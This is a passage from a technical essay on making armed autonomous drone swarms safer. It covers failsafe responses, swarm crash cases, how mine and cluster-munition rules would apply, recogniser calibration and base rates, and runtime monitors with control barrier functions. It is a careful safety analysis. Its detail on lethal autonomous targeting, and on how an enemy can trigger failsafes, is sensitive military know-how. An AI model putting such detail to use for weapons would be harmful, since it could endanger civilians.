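| On mission | Link lost | Wait one minute, then return | Continue within the limits if the commander approved flight without a link. Otherwise withdraw permission, wait one minute and return |
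| On mission | Position too uncertain for the geofence | Stop, and land if the position does not recover | Withdraw permission, land and deactivate |
| On mission | Battery has just enough charge to return | Return | Withdraw permission and return |
| On mission | Fault in the recogniser's camera | Return | Withdraw permission and return |
| On mission | Disagreement with another drone about position, time or permissions | Move apart and return | Withdraw permission, move apart and return |
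| On mission | Time limit reached | Return | Withdraw permission and return |
| On mission | Link and position both lost | Land | Withdraw permission, land and deactivate |
| Returning | Position lost, or too little charge to get back | Land | Land and deactivate |
| Waiting | Link returns | Resume the mission | Wait for a human to issue a new permission or order a return |
| Returning or landing | Link returns | Continue unless the pilot takes over | Continue without permission unless the operator redirects it |
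| On the ground | Link returns | Report position | Report position and stay deactivated |

Self-destruction is left out because it is acceptable only over ground the commander knows to be empty. In the example, the commander found no civilians in the rectangle, so destroying a drone there in the first few minutes might be defensible. But a drone whose position estimate has failed can't confirm that it is still inside the rectangle. An army that worries more about leaving munitions behind than about falling debris could reasonably choose differently, but it should make that choice separately for each area.

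PX4's rule of choosing the more severe response is simple and easy to check. But it ranks responses broadly by how drastic they are for the aircraft, which may not match the harm to people. For example, PX4 ranks landing as more severe than returning, but landing would be the worse choice for an armed drone that is above a busy street and has a working position estimate and a charged battery.

Five things can fail: the link, position, battery, camera and agreement with other drones. That makes ten possible pairs of failures, or 20 if the order matters. A reviewer can go through all of them, and PX4 provides a simulator for testing combinations. Some pairs are more likely than they look. For example, if a drone estimates its position from camera images, a dirty lens may disable both the recogniser and the position estimate. The 12 drones routinely lose their links, so any other failure comes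 on top of a lost link, and nobody on the ground can help with it.

When two drones disagree, the swarm may not be able to tell which one is wrong. PX4 has a similar problem with two satellite receivers on one aircraft. By default, it treats them as conflicting if their positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically, and in flight the conflict has to last two seconds. The operator can have the aircraft return or land when this happens. Similarly, if two drones in a swarm report incompatible positions, both could give up their permissions. Letting the majority decide would be less cautious, because false satellite signals can shift most of the swarm's position estimates in the same way.

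The two autopilots also respond differently when a fault clears. In PX4, the mission resumes if a satellite receiver fault clears during the initial hold, but a return or landing that has already begun continues. ArduPilot's advanced options normally send the aircraft back to its interrupted mission when the link or satellite position recovers. The operator can change this response for link recovery, and can also cap the number of losses after which the aircraft may resume.

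Resuming the mission when a lost link returns is convenient for a survey flight. An armed drone should instead wait for a human to check current information and issue a new permission with its own time limit, because a family could have arrived during even a ten-minute outage. The drone also needs to authenticate the new permission. The EU already requires civil drones in classes C2 and C3 to protect their links against unauthorised access, unless they are tethered.

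### When many drones fail together

The clearest public example of a failure across a swarm comes from a light show. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, says that the pilot soon noticed, by eye and from errors on the ground computer, that many of the drones were out of position. The drones still moved on automatically towards the show area.

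The wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 metres a second, according to DroneXL (2025). The pilot ordered a hold, but 427 drones ended up in the harbour. Some collided with each other, and the ATSB also recorded failsafe activations and drones leaving the geofence. *Drone Swarm Goes Awry* (Werfelman, 2025) reports that the ground computer lost contact with about 400 drones. This loss of contact is consistent with wind as the original cause, since the first errors concerned position.

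A hold was a poor remedy for this failure because the wind had left many drones at once unable to stay where they were. PX4 can respond to high wind by returning or landing, among other options, but by default it does nothing. The ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) stressed the importance of effective checklists and of operators knowing what their system can do and what data it provides.

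At FOCA's assumed rate of one failure per 100 flight hours, 500 drones flying for ten minutes, or about 83 flight hours in total, should have less than one failure. The swarm lost 85 per cent of its aircraft to a common cause, so the loss could not have been predicted from an average failure rate.

The ATSB is investigating a similar, more recent accident in which 89 drones were lost when they hit the water and the ground during a display at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described "cascading failures" and drones that seemed well outside their flying zones, one of which fell within metres of people. Investigators have not established the cause, so we don't yet know whether any failsafe made matters worse.

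An army could reduce this risk by making its drones stop at a checkpoint while they are still in radio contact. Each drone would check its position, battery and wind estimate, and would continue only if a human approved. In Melbourne, the swarm moved towards the show area automatically, which left no opportunity for this check. A checkpoint can't help with a storm that arrives later, so every drone also needs its own wind limit.

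### What the rules on mines and cluster munitions would demand

Mines are an older example of weapons that nobody can recall. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the CCW, distinguishes three ways to end the danger automatically. Self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralization makes it inoperable through a built-in mechanism, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of an essential component.

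For anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft, the protocol sets two figures. The design must ensure that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a self-deactivating backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. If one mine in ten does fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most one per cent of those:

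$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

This works only if the backup is reliable in mines whose main mechanism has failed. Testing the backup only on healthy mines could miss a fault, such as a leaking case, that damages both mechanisms.

The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, so a drone in flight is not a mine. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle might be close enough to that definition to need a lawyer's opinion. The protocol requires remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles to have, where feasible, a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a self-deactivating backup, but it sets no percentages for them. The United Nations lists 107 parties to the protocol. The figures are a precedent for the 12 drones but do not legally bind them.

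They would be a fairly weak precedent if an army copied them unchanged. Suppose that none of the four armed drones finds a target and all four try to destroy themselves. If they fail independently at the permitted rate of 10 per cent, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one remains and a one in 10,000 chance that all four do. If every failure has the same cause, such as a software error that appears only in severe cold, all four could remain after one mission in ten, with none left after the others. Both cases satisfy the 10 per cent limit, so a standard for swarms should also restrict failures with a common cause.

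Thirty days is also far too long for a drone with a 20-minute permission. A better rule would require the munition to become unable to function within minutes of the permission expiring, with a backup that takes hours. Letting the flight battery run down may not work as that backup. A drone that draws 50 watts and has a 30-minute battery stores 25 watt-hours. If a fifth of that is left after landing, it could power electronics drawing one watt for five hours, or a tenth of a watt for about two days. Someone could also recharge the battery, so draining it would not disable the munition permanently.

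By contrast, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, exempts munitions that have five features, without setting a failure rate. These requirements are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

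The crew launches the 12 drones separately, so they are probably not submunitions, which a parent munition has to disperse or release. If a missile released them, four armed drones would meet the limit of fewer than ten, but 12 would not. A drone weighing a kilogram or two would fail the weight test however well its self-destruct mechanism worked. Weight and number are easy to inspect and do not change in battle, whereas an inspector can't see reliability.

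The protocol's percentages apply to how manufacturers design and build mines, not to how many remained after a battle. A self-destruct mechanism that works on a test range may do worse after a hard landing in mud or snow. The Melbourne accident shows how wide the gap between design and performance can be for drones, though its losses were counted in aircraft, not failed self-destruct mechanisms. An army that adopts a figure such as one in ten should test whole drones after crashes, in the cold and with drained batteries, and report the results by mission as well as on average.

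### Failsafes that an enemy can trigger

An enemy that can jam the link can trigger any failsafe that starts when the link is lost. If the drones return, the enemy has stopped the attack and may learn where the crew is. If they land, the enemy may collect them. If they destroy themselves, the enemy has destroyed the swarm by jamming it and has some control over where the debris falls. Nordic Wing's condition that the loss be "prolonged" should prevent brief interference from triggering the failsafe, but a longer delay also lets the drones fly unsupervised for longer.

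This gives armies a strong reason to have their drones ignore a lost link. PX4 lets operators disable the lost-link response entirely or only in chosen flight modes, which has ordinary civil uses. On an armed drone, the same setting determines whether an attack continues when nobody can stop it. The setting belongs in the mission file with the area and the time limit, where the commander has to approve it for each mission.

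Interference with satellite positioning raises the same problem, and the drone can't ignore it because it needs to know its position to stay inside the fence. It can check its position with its camera and stored map before abandoning the attack. If the check fails, the enemy has succeeded in stopping the attack, and the army has to accept this if it wants the area limit to hold.

The commander should therefore assume that the enemy chooses when and where these failsafes start, and ask whether the result would be acceptable at every point on the route. Withdrawing the permission to attack is acceptable almost anywhere, because a false alarm loses the army a mission but doesn't increase the risk to anyone on the ground. Self-destruction is acceptable only where the ground below is empty. Its trigger should be something the enemy can't easily influence, such as an onboard timer, and even then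 the drone needs trustworthy position data before it destroys itself.

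## Deciding when the onboard recogniser must refuse to act

A failsafe starts only when the drone detects a failure. A drone with a charged battery, an accurate position and a clean lens can still mistake a combine harvester for an armoured vehicle without registering a fault. The army therefore has to decide before launch how much evidence the drone needs before it may attack. If the evidence is too weak or too unfamiliar, the recogniser should give the object no label. Engineers call this abstention.

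### Turning a score into a decision

The recogniser gives each object it boxes a class and a score, such as "armoured vehicle" and 0.90. Ordinary software then discards any detection whose score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as a farm lorry labelled "armoured vehicle", but causes more misses, in which a real armoured vehicle goes unreported.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains why a score of 0.90 may not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. In a common design, the network's last step exponentiates its raw outputs and divides each by their total. This makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one, as probabilities do, but it doesn't make them match how often the network is right. In the paper's example, the scores were too close to zero and one. Engineers can calibrate the scores by running the network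 on pictures with known answers and converting each score to the success rate they observe. By the definition in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detections with a calibrated score of 0.8 are right about four times in five.

To measure calibration error, engineers sort detections into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that was right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b \rvert$$

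Here *n_b* is the number of detections in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a group of 100 detections has an average score of 0.90 and 70 of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. Calibration on one set of pictures may not carry over to another. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on postal digits and house numbers had a calibration error of about 1.5 points on familiar material and 16.2 on a different collection of handwritten digits, and reading digits is much easier than recognising vehicles from the air.

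Once a score is calibrated, the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use a simple rule for this. Let λ be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and *p* the calibrated probability that a detection is real. Discarding the detection has an expected cost of λ*p*, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the software should keep it when

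$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A self-driving car that slows down needlessly does little harm, so its designers might accept four false alarms to avoid one miss and set the threshold at 0.2. In an attack, a false alarm does more harm than a miss. A commander who considers one wrong attack as bad as 99 missed targets should set λ to 1/99 and the threshold to 0.99.

The same drone may need a low threshold for people. If the army forbids attacks while the camera detects anyone outside a vehicle, the dangerous error is missing a person, so even weak evidence of a person should stop the attack. A single threshold for every class would be too low for vehicles or too high for people.

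### Why rare targets make alarms less reliable

If a recogniser finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects, most of its alarms will still be false when only one object in 200 is a military vehicle. Among 20,000 objects, it would find 95 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flag 199 of the other 19,900 objects. Only 95 of its 294 alarms, or about 32 per cent, would be right.

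At a site where one object in 20 is a military vehicle, the same recogniser finds 950 of 1,000 military vehicles and wrongly flags 190 of 19,000 other objects, so about 83 per cent of its alarms are right. Its error rates don't account for the base rate, which is the share of objects that are military vehicles. The table compares the recogniser at this setting with a stricter one that finds fewer military vehicles but wrongly flags only one in 1,000 other objects.

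| Military vehicles among all objects | Alarms that are right if it finds 95% and wrongly flags 1% | Alarms that are right if it finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 97% |
| 1 in 200 | 32% | 78% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 26% |

If the 12 drones used the looser setting in an area where one object in 200 is a military vehicle, an average of 2.7 of their four attacks would hit something else, even though the swarm would stay within its cap on engagements. The stricter setting would reduce the average to 0.9, which is still a lot for a weapon that nobody can recall.

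Calibration doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated score depends on the base rate where engineers calibrated it. Suppose a score of 0.90 is right nine times in ten where one object in 20 is military. Its odds of being right are 9 to 1. If the base rate falls to one in 200 and nothing else changes, the new probability *p′* follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 9 \times \frac{1/199}{1/19} \approx 0.86$$

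which gives about 46 per cent. The threshold would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.99 to keep nine alarms in ten right. A threshold that an army approved on a training range full of tanks can therefore fail on a farm road, even in the same light and with the same types of vehicle.

The base rate can also fall during a mission. If the rectangle contains 100 vehicles and five are armoured, 83 per cent of the looser setting's alarms are right at first. After three armoured vehicles are destroyed, two of the remaining 97 vehicles are armoured, and 67 per cent of alarms are right. This assumes that the recogniser ignores the three wrecks, which it may not.

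The commander has to estimate the base rate from surveillance before launch and should use a low estimate. If analysts used the same recogniser to count the vehicles, its false alarms would make the estimate too high. Choosing a place with almost no civilian vehicles puts fewer people at risk and also makes each alarm more likely to be right.

### How conditions and compression change the errors

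Error rates can also change with the weather and time of day. Taylor and colleagues tested an unchanged detector on road pictures taken in several kinds of weather. With a threshold set on clear-day pictures to miss at most 20 per cent of objects, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. New thresholds for night pictures restored the 20 per cent limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. In a separate collection of bad-weather pictures, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25 per cent of objects in fog.

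A drone could in principle switch thresholds with the weather, but the team's camera-based weather estimators failed to separate fog from other conditions. It would be safer for the commander of the 12 drones to check the forecast and the time of sunset, and not to launch in conditions the army has not tested. The army would also need its own measurements, because the study fixed the miss rate and let the false-alarm rate vary, while an army should hold the false-alarm rate fixed and accept however many misses result.

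Accuracy can also vary widely between seemingly similar places. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran one image classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. They attribute the variation to video quality. The classifier was a general-purpose model not specially trained on these vehicles, so a dedicated recogniser might do better on all three. But a combined accuracy figure would hide the poor result on the second video, so a buyer should ask for results by site.

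The buyer should also ask which classes a test treated as separate. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested models for military use but merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class. A high score on such a test is no evidence that a model can tell a bus from a tank, although the merged class was reasonable for comparing how well models find vehicles.

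Camouflage makes it harder to tell vehicle types apart even when the vehicle is plainly visible. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on seven of those types, with 190 pictures without camouflage and 303 with it. Camouflage lowered its score from 86.6 to 56.8 on a 100-point scale that combines correct naming with accurate boxes around the vehicles. Foliage reduced the score most, to 54.1. The seven types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, so in some wars confusing one type with another could lead to an attack on friendly troops.

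Most of these pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the size of the drop may not apply to a drone. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, but the detector still did much worse than on uncamouflaged vehicles. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, warned that nobody would know how well synthetic training matched battle until armies deployed the systems.

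Decoys cause a different error, and few public test results cover them. A good decoy is designed to have the features the network learned, some of which a camouflaged tank lacks. An inflatable tank like those at Camp Blanding might therefore score highly, and a stricter threshold would not necessarily prevent the attack. The strike would achieve little or nothing militarily but could still harm people nearby. A reviewer should expect the test set to include decoys and ask for a separate false-alarm rate for them.

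The army itself can also change the recogniser's errors when it compresses the network to run on a small processor. Engineers usually compress a network by storing its parameters less precisely, for instance with 8 bits each instead of 32. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) did this to a network that finds ships in satellite pictures. With the threshold unchanged at 0.30, the share of ships it found fell from 83.8 to 76.1 per cent, and false alarms fell from 236 to 198. The compressed network gave lower scores than the original did to three-quarters of the ships that both versions found. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of the missed ships but increased false alarms.

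Compression can also do damage that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) compressed an image classifier to 4 bits. Its accuracy barely changed on clean pictures, from 79.85 to 78.94 per cent, but fell from 39.46 to 33.84 per cent on pictures with severely altered contrast. An army should therefore calibrate and test the compressed version on the drone's own processor, with both good and bad pictures, and not rely on desktop results from the original network alone.

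Formal guarantees need the same care. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate a bound on the chance of failure in one environment, then use new data to estimate how likely it is that their model also covers another. They tested the method on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car, in conditions very different from a battlefield, but a certificate for a recogniser could usefully state both the failure bound and the probability that the model covers the new environment.

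### Refusing what the network has never seen

A network trained on only ten classes has to fit a new object into one of them or ignore it. Researchers have built checks that use the network's scores or internal values to flag unfamiliar objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested such checks with several detectors. Some unknown objects were close to a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs, and others were much less similar.

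The checks correctly identified about 14 per cent of the unknown objects that resembled a known class and 3 to 9 per cent of those that resembled one least. They missed most of the rest because the detector never put a box around them, so there was nothing to check. The detector was more likely to box objects that resembled a known class, but also more likely to mislabel them.

An armed drone does no harm by ignoring a strange object in an empty field, because it doesn't attack. The danger is a civilian object that resembles a target, such as a tracked excavator, or an unfamiliar object beside a real target, such as a tent with people inside. A check for unfamiliar objects may prevent some attacks on the excavator, but it won't help with the tent if the detector never draws a box around it.

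An abstention must also hold for more than one picture. A drone that keeps looking until one picture passes the threshold has in effect lowered the threshold. If each picture has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 pictures is 63 per cent. At 30 milliseconds per picture, 100 pictures take three seconds. The army should limit how often the drone may re-examine an object, and require later evidence to outweigh the earlier refusals.

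### Checking the answer against known facts

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong in the unfamiliar cases where the drone needs it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking the network's output against the known dimensions of a runway. The network finds the runway's four corners in an image and estimates the likely error for each. Other software then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, given the runway's dimensions.

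The software next calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If *r* is the difference between the two locations along one axis of the picture and σ is the error the network predicted, the check is roughly

$$T = \sum_k \left(\frac{r_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

A large *T* means the corners are in positions that are impossible for a real runway, so the system rejects the picture. Four corners supply eight measurements, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements are left for finding errors. Three corners would leave none.

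The team used 10,093 pictures for training and 1,261 for validation. The network used for the check had an average error of 0.8 pixels, and its error estimates were slightly too small. The team then simulated a serious mistake by moving the predicted far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the check clearly separated these cases from the normal ones. However, this tested only one kind of artificial error, and the method gets weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, the wrong corners can still fit a possible runway and the check can't detect the fault.

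A drone looking for vehicles has fewer fixed facts to check against than an aircraft approaching a known runway, but it can still check size. It can estimate an object's length from its own height and camera angle, and refuse to attack if something classified as a tank is only four metres long. This depends on a good height estimate, and a full-size inflatable tank would pass. The check is still valuable because it can catch mistakes that the network scores too highly for any threshold to stop.

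### Repeated pictures and second sensors

Another common safeguard is to wait until the recogniser has identified the same object in several pictures in a row. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that matches boxes between pictures by their overlap and raises an alarm only if the object persists, which removes brief errors caused by noise or a passing shadow. *Wireless Networks That See* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a system that locates drones by radio. In one setting, seven plausibility checks, including consistency over time, cut false outputs from 30.7 to 0.3 per trial, while the share of drones detected fell from 97.5 to 94.4 per cent. In another setting, based on a mapped site, the reduction in false outputs was smaller, from 8.7 to 1.9 per trial.

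Multiplying the error rates of successive pictures would be a serious mistake, because the pictures are not independent. If they were, a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each picture would mean a one in ten billion chance of five in a row. But five pictures at 30 milliseconds each take 0.15 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves only three metres, so it sees nearly the same view each time. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of an oncoming car whose reflective surface causes the same error in picture after picture.

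Suppose half of the recogniser's false alarms have persistent causes, such as a lorry that looks like a tank from one side. Even if confirmation removes all the other false alarms and loses no real targets, the recogniser still wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of non-targets. If one object in 200 is a target, the share of alarms that are correct rises only from 32 to 49 per cent. Pictures from different sides and distances would be better evidence, though a lorry that resembles a tank from every side would still cause a false alarm.

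Misses can persist in the same way. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 study of self-driving cars, found in simulations that the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more than the share of pictures in which the car detected the vehicle ahead. An armed drone could kill a person it loses sight of for the whole ten-second final approach, even if its average detection rate is excellent, whereas losing sight of them for one picture may not matter. The drone should therefore remember a person it has seen and not treat their disappearance from the picture as permission to attack.

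A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, may catch errors that more images from the first sensor can't, but the two can fail for related reasons. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and laser-based lidar can both miss the same stationary object because their software struggles to separate it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software and alignment faults can make the combined result unreliable even when each sensor appears healthy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found in preliminary tests that separate networks don't guarantee independent errors either.

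Drones can also agree because they are all making the same mistake. In *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026), several radio receivers could agree on a drone's false position because the same surface had reflected the signal to all of them. The 12 drones carry identical recognisers, so a lorry that fools one may fool the rest. Jamming also prevents them from comparing results. A reviewer should ask how often the sensors or drones are wrong together, since this can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

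### A correct type and an unlawful target

Even a perfect recogniser can't determine whether friendly troops have captured an armoured vehicle, whether its crew has abandoned it or whether it is carrying wounded soldiers. An abandoned vehicle may still be a lawful target if the enemy could recover it, but the military advantage may be small and civilians may be taking parts from it. An armoured ambulance can have the same hull as a troop carrier, and a drone viewing it from the wrong side may not detect the protective emblem.

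A commander's confidence that a target is lawful depends on how reliably the recogniser identifies its type and how many objects of that type are lawful targets. Suppose a detection has a 97 per cent chance of being the right type, and surveillance suggests that 90 per cent of vehicles of that type in the area are lawful targets. The chance that the object is a lawful target is then 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87 per cent. A perfect recogniser would raise this only to 90 per cent. Proportionality would still need a separate assessment.

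More training data might help the recogniser detect visible signs such as an emblem or open hatches. But GovAI doesn't expect small drones to carry a model that can reliably reason about context yet, and even a very capable model couldn't see wounded soldiers through a vehicle's hull.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons, Arkin among them, argue that machines could eventually make fewer identification errors than people. A recogniser doesn't get tired or frightened, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, under stress, mistook an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for an attacking fighter and shot it down, although the ship's systems showed it climbing.

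The argument is plausible for a narrow task such as distinguishing two types of tank in clear pictures. But a drone pilot watching video from a shelter, perhaps over a fibre-optic cable, is under less pressure than a soldier facing an approaching car. If the army could have used that pilot, the recogniser should be compared with the pilot. People can also use information outside the picture. In the June trial of Swarm Forge, it was the human commanders who rejected the civilian Chevrolets as targets.

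In a fair test, pilots and the recogniser would judge the same recorded approaches from places neither had seen, with realistic numbers of civilian vehicles, decoys, ambulances and surrendering crews. Both could refuse to act. The testers would compare false alarms at the same share of targets found, because a recogniser that almost never attacks can easily have fewer false alarms. They should also test tired pilots under time pressure, and pilots working with the recogniser, since the two together may do best.

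Combat records could add to this evidence. Auterion's reported total of 6,000 autonomous strikes doesn't show how many hit the wrong object or how many mistakes a pilot would have made. Independent reviewers would need the recordings, including those of attacks that people or software refused, and a reliable way to establish what each target was. They should also measure how errors cluster. Because 12 copies of one network can all make the same mistake, where 12 pilots might make different ones, a swarm could have a lower average error rate than pilots and still have a greater risk of several wrong attacks in a single mission.

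## Adding a simple monitor that can override the learned software

Testing cannot find every mistake in a recogniser or in other learned software that steers a drone and decides when it attacks. An army can limit the damage from those mistakes by adding a runtime monitor, a small program that can override the learned software. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

### A complex program with a simple one behind it

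Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, worked out the approach in the 1990s. He explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using programs that sort lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one proved correct. They run the fast program, prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, and check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow program, so the final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

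A complex controller, which may include neural networks, normally flies the drone. A backup controller can do very little, perhaps only brake and hover, but engineers can verify it. A monitor repeatedly predicts whether the drone is about to break a limit, and if it is, a switch hands control to the backup.

The Simplex architecture, Sha's design for machines that move, needs a different check from the sorting example because software often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. The monitor instead predicts the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command only if the backup could recover from that state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight software is complex, but the aircraft also carries a simpler controller based on the older 747's. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler controller can handle.

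The monitor has to switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots with this kind of monitor, gives an exact rule for when to switch. Every Δ seconds, the monitor checks whether any possible command could take the machine out of its safe region within 2Δ seconds. If so, the backup takes over. The monitor checks two periods ahead so that the backup runs at least once before the machine can leave the region.

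The backup needs 40 metres to stop a drone that has a top speed of 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the drone can travel another 4 metres in two monitoring periods, so the monitor has to switch to the backup 44 metres from the fence. A monitor that runs only once a second would have to switch at 80 metres.

The proof behind this rule assumes almost nothing about the learned software except which commands it could give. An army could therefore replace that software without redoing the proof, as long as the new version can't give a command the proof didn't cover. The proof also requires a verified backup and position estimates that are accurate within known bounds.

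Desai and colleagues tested SOTER in 104 hours of simulated drone flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly but the computer had not run the backup program in time. The proof was sound, but it assumed timing that the computer did not meet. The team believes that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, which is plausible. The simulated city also had no wind and no moving obstacles.

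The monitor did not slow the drone down much. On one course, the drone took 10 seconds with the complex controller alone, 14 with the monitor and backup added, and 24 with the backup alone. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that ran several such monitors in a simulated surveillance task with more than one robot.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is a civil aviation standard for this design and covers uncrewed aircraft of every size. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, have explained the reasoning behind its revision.

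The standard separates the limit from the point at which the monitor acts. For the 12 drones, the edge of the rectangle would be the limit, and a line 44 metres inside it would be the trigger. Crossing the trigger is normal and starts a recovery, but crossing the limit means that the runtime assurance has failed. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

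Designers also have to work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and those in which the backup can correct it. The standard covers only conditions in which both are possible. If engineers have verified the drone's braking only in calm air, flight in a strong tailwind is not covered, even if the monitor detects the fence perfectly. ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex software, which is sensible because having a monitor could tempt them to accept a poor recogniser.

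### Keeping a quantity above zero

A monitor that waits for the trigger and then brakes hard is safe but abrupt. A control barrier function allows a smoother correction. *h* is a quantity that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge *h* is large, so it may fall quickly. As *h* shrinks, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A drone that starts inside therefore stays inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is a standard account of the theory. In the usual version, the software passes on the permitted command closest to the one the complex controller gave, so it changes nothing while the drone is well inside.

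For a drone flying straight at its fence, *h* can simply be the remaining distance. If the drone's speed is *v*, then *dh/dt* is −*v*, and the rule becomes

$$v \le \alpha h$$

With α at 0.2 per second, the drone may fly at 20 metres a second when it is 100 metres from the fence, 10 when it is 50 metres away and 2 when it is 10 metres away.

A real drone can't change its speed instantly. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) points out that a rule may become impossible to obey when acceleration is limited. Following *v* = α*h* requires braking at α*v*, or 4 metres per second squared at first, which this drone can manage. If α were 1, the rule would allow full speed until 20 metres from the fence and then require braking at 20 metres per second squared. The drone would need 40 metres to stop, so it would end up 20 metres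 outside the fence.

The usual remedy is to apply the same condition again, to the gap between the permitted speed and the actual speed. If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, this gives

$$u \le \alpha^2 h - 2\alpha v$$

With α at 0.2, a drone at full speed has to start braking 200 metres out. The designer still has to check that the motors can brake as hard as the formula requires.

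### When the estimated position is wrong

All of this uses the software's estimate of the distance to the fence. Suppose drift has made that estimate 100 metres too long. Under the simple speed rule, the drone does the following.

| Estimated distance to the fence | Permitted speed | True position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 m/s | At the fence |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 50 m outside |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 90 m outside |

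The drone crosses the real fence at full speed, and ten seconds later it is about 86 metres outside. The recorded value of *h* never falls below zero, so the breach does not appear in the flight log. An investigator would need an independent record of the drone's position to discover it.

Designers can subtract the largest likely position error from *h*, which has the same effect as widening the geofence's margin. In simulations, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) found that an ordinary barrier function allowed more collisions as the error grew, and that it was unclear how to tune fixed allowances to the error. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) varies the allowance with the estimated uncertainty. In one set of simulated flights, the area it treated as unsafe when it first intervened was on average 3.65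 times as large as the ordinary method's. This method works only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

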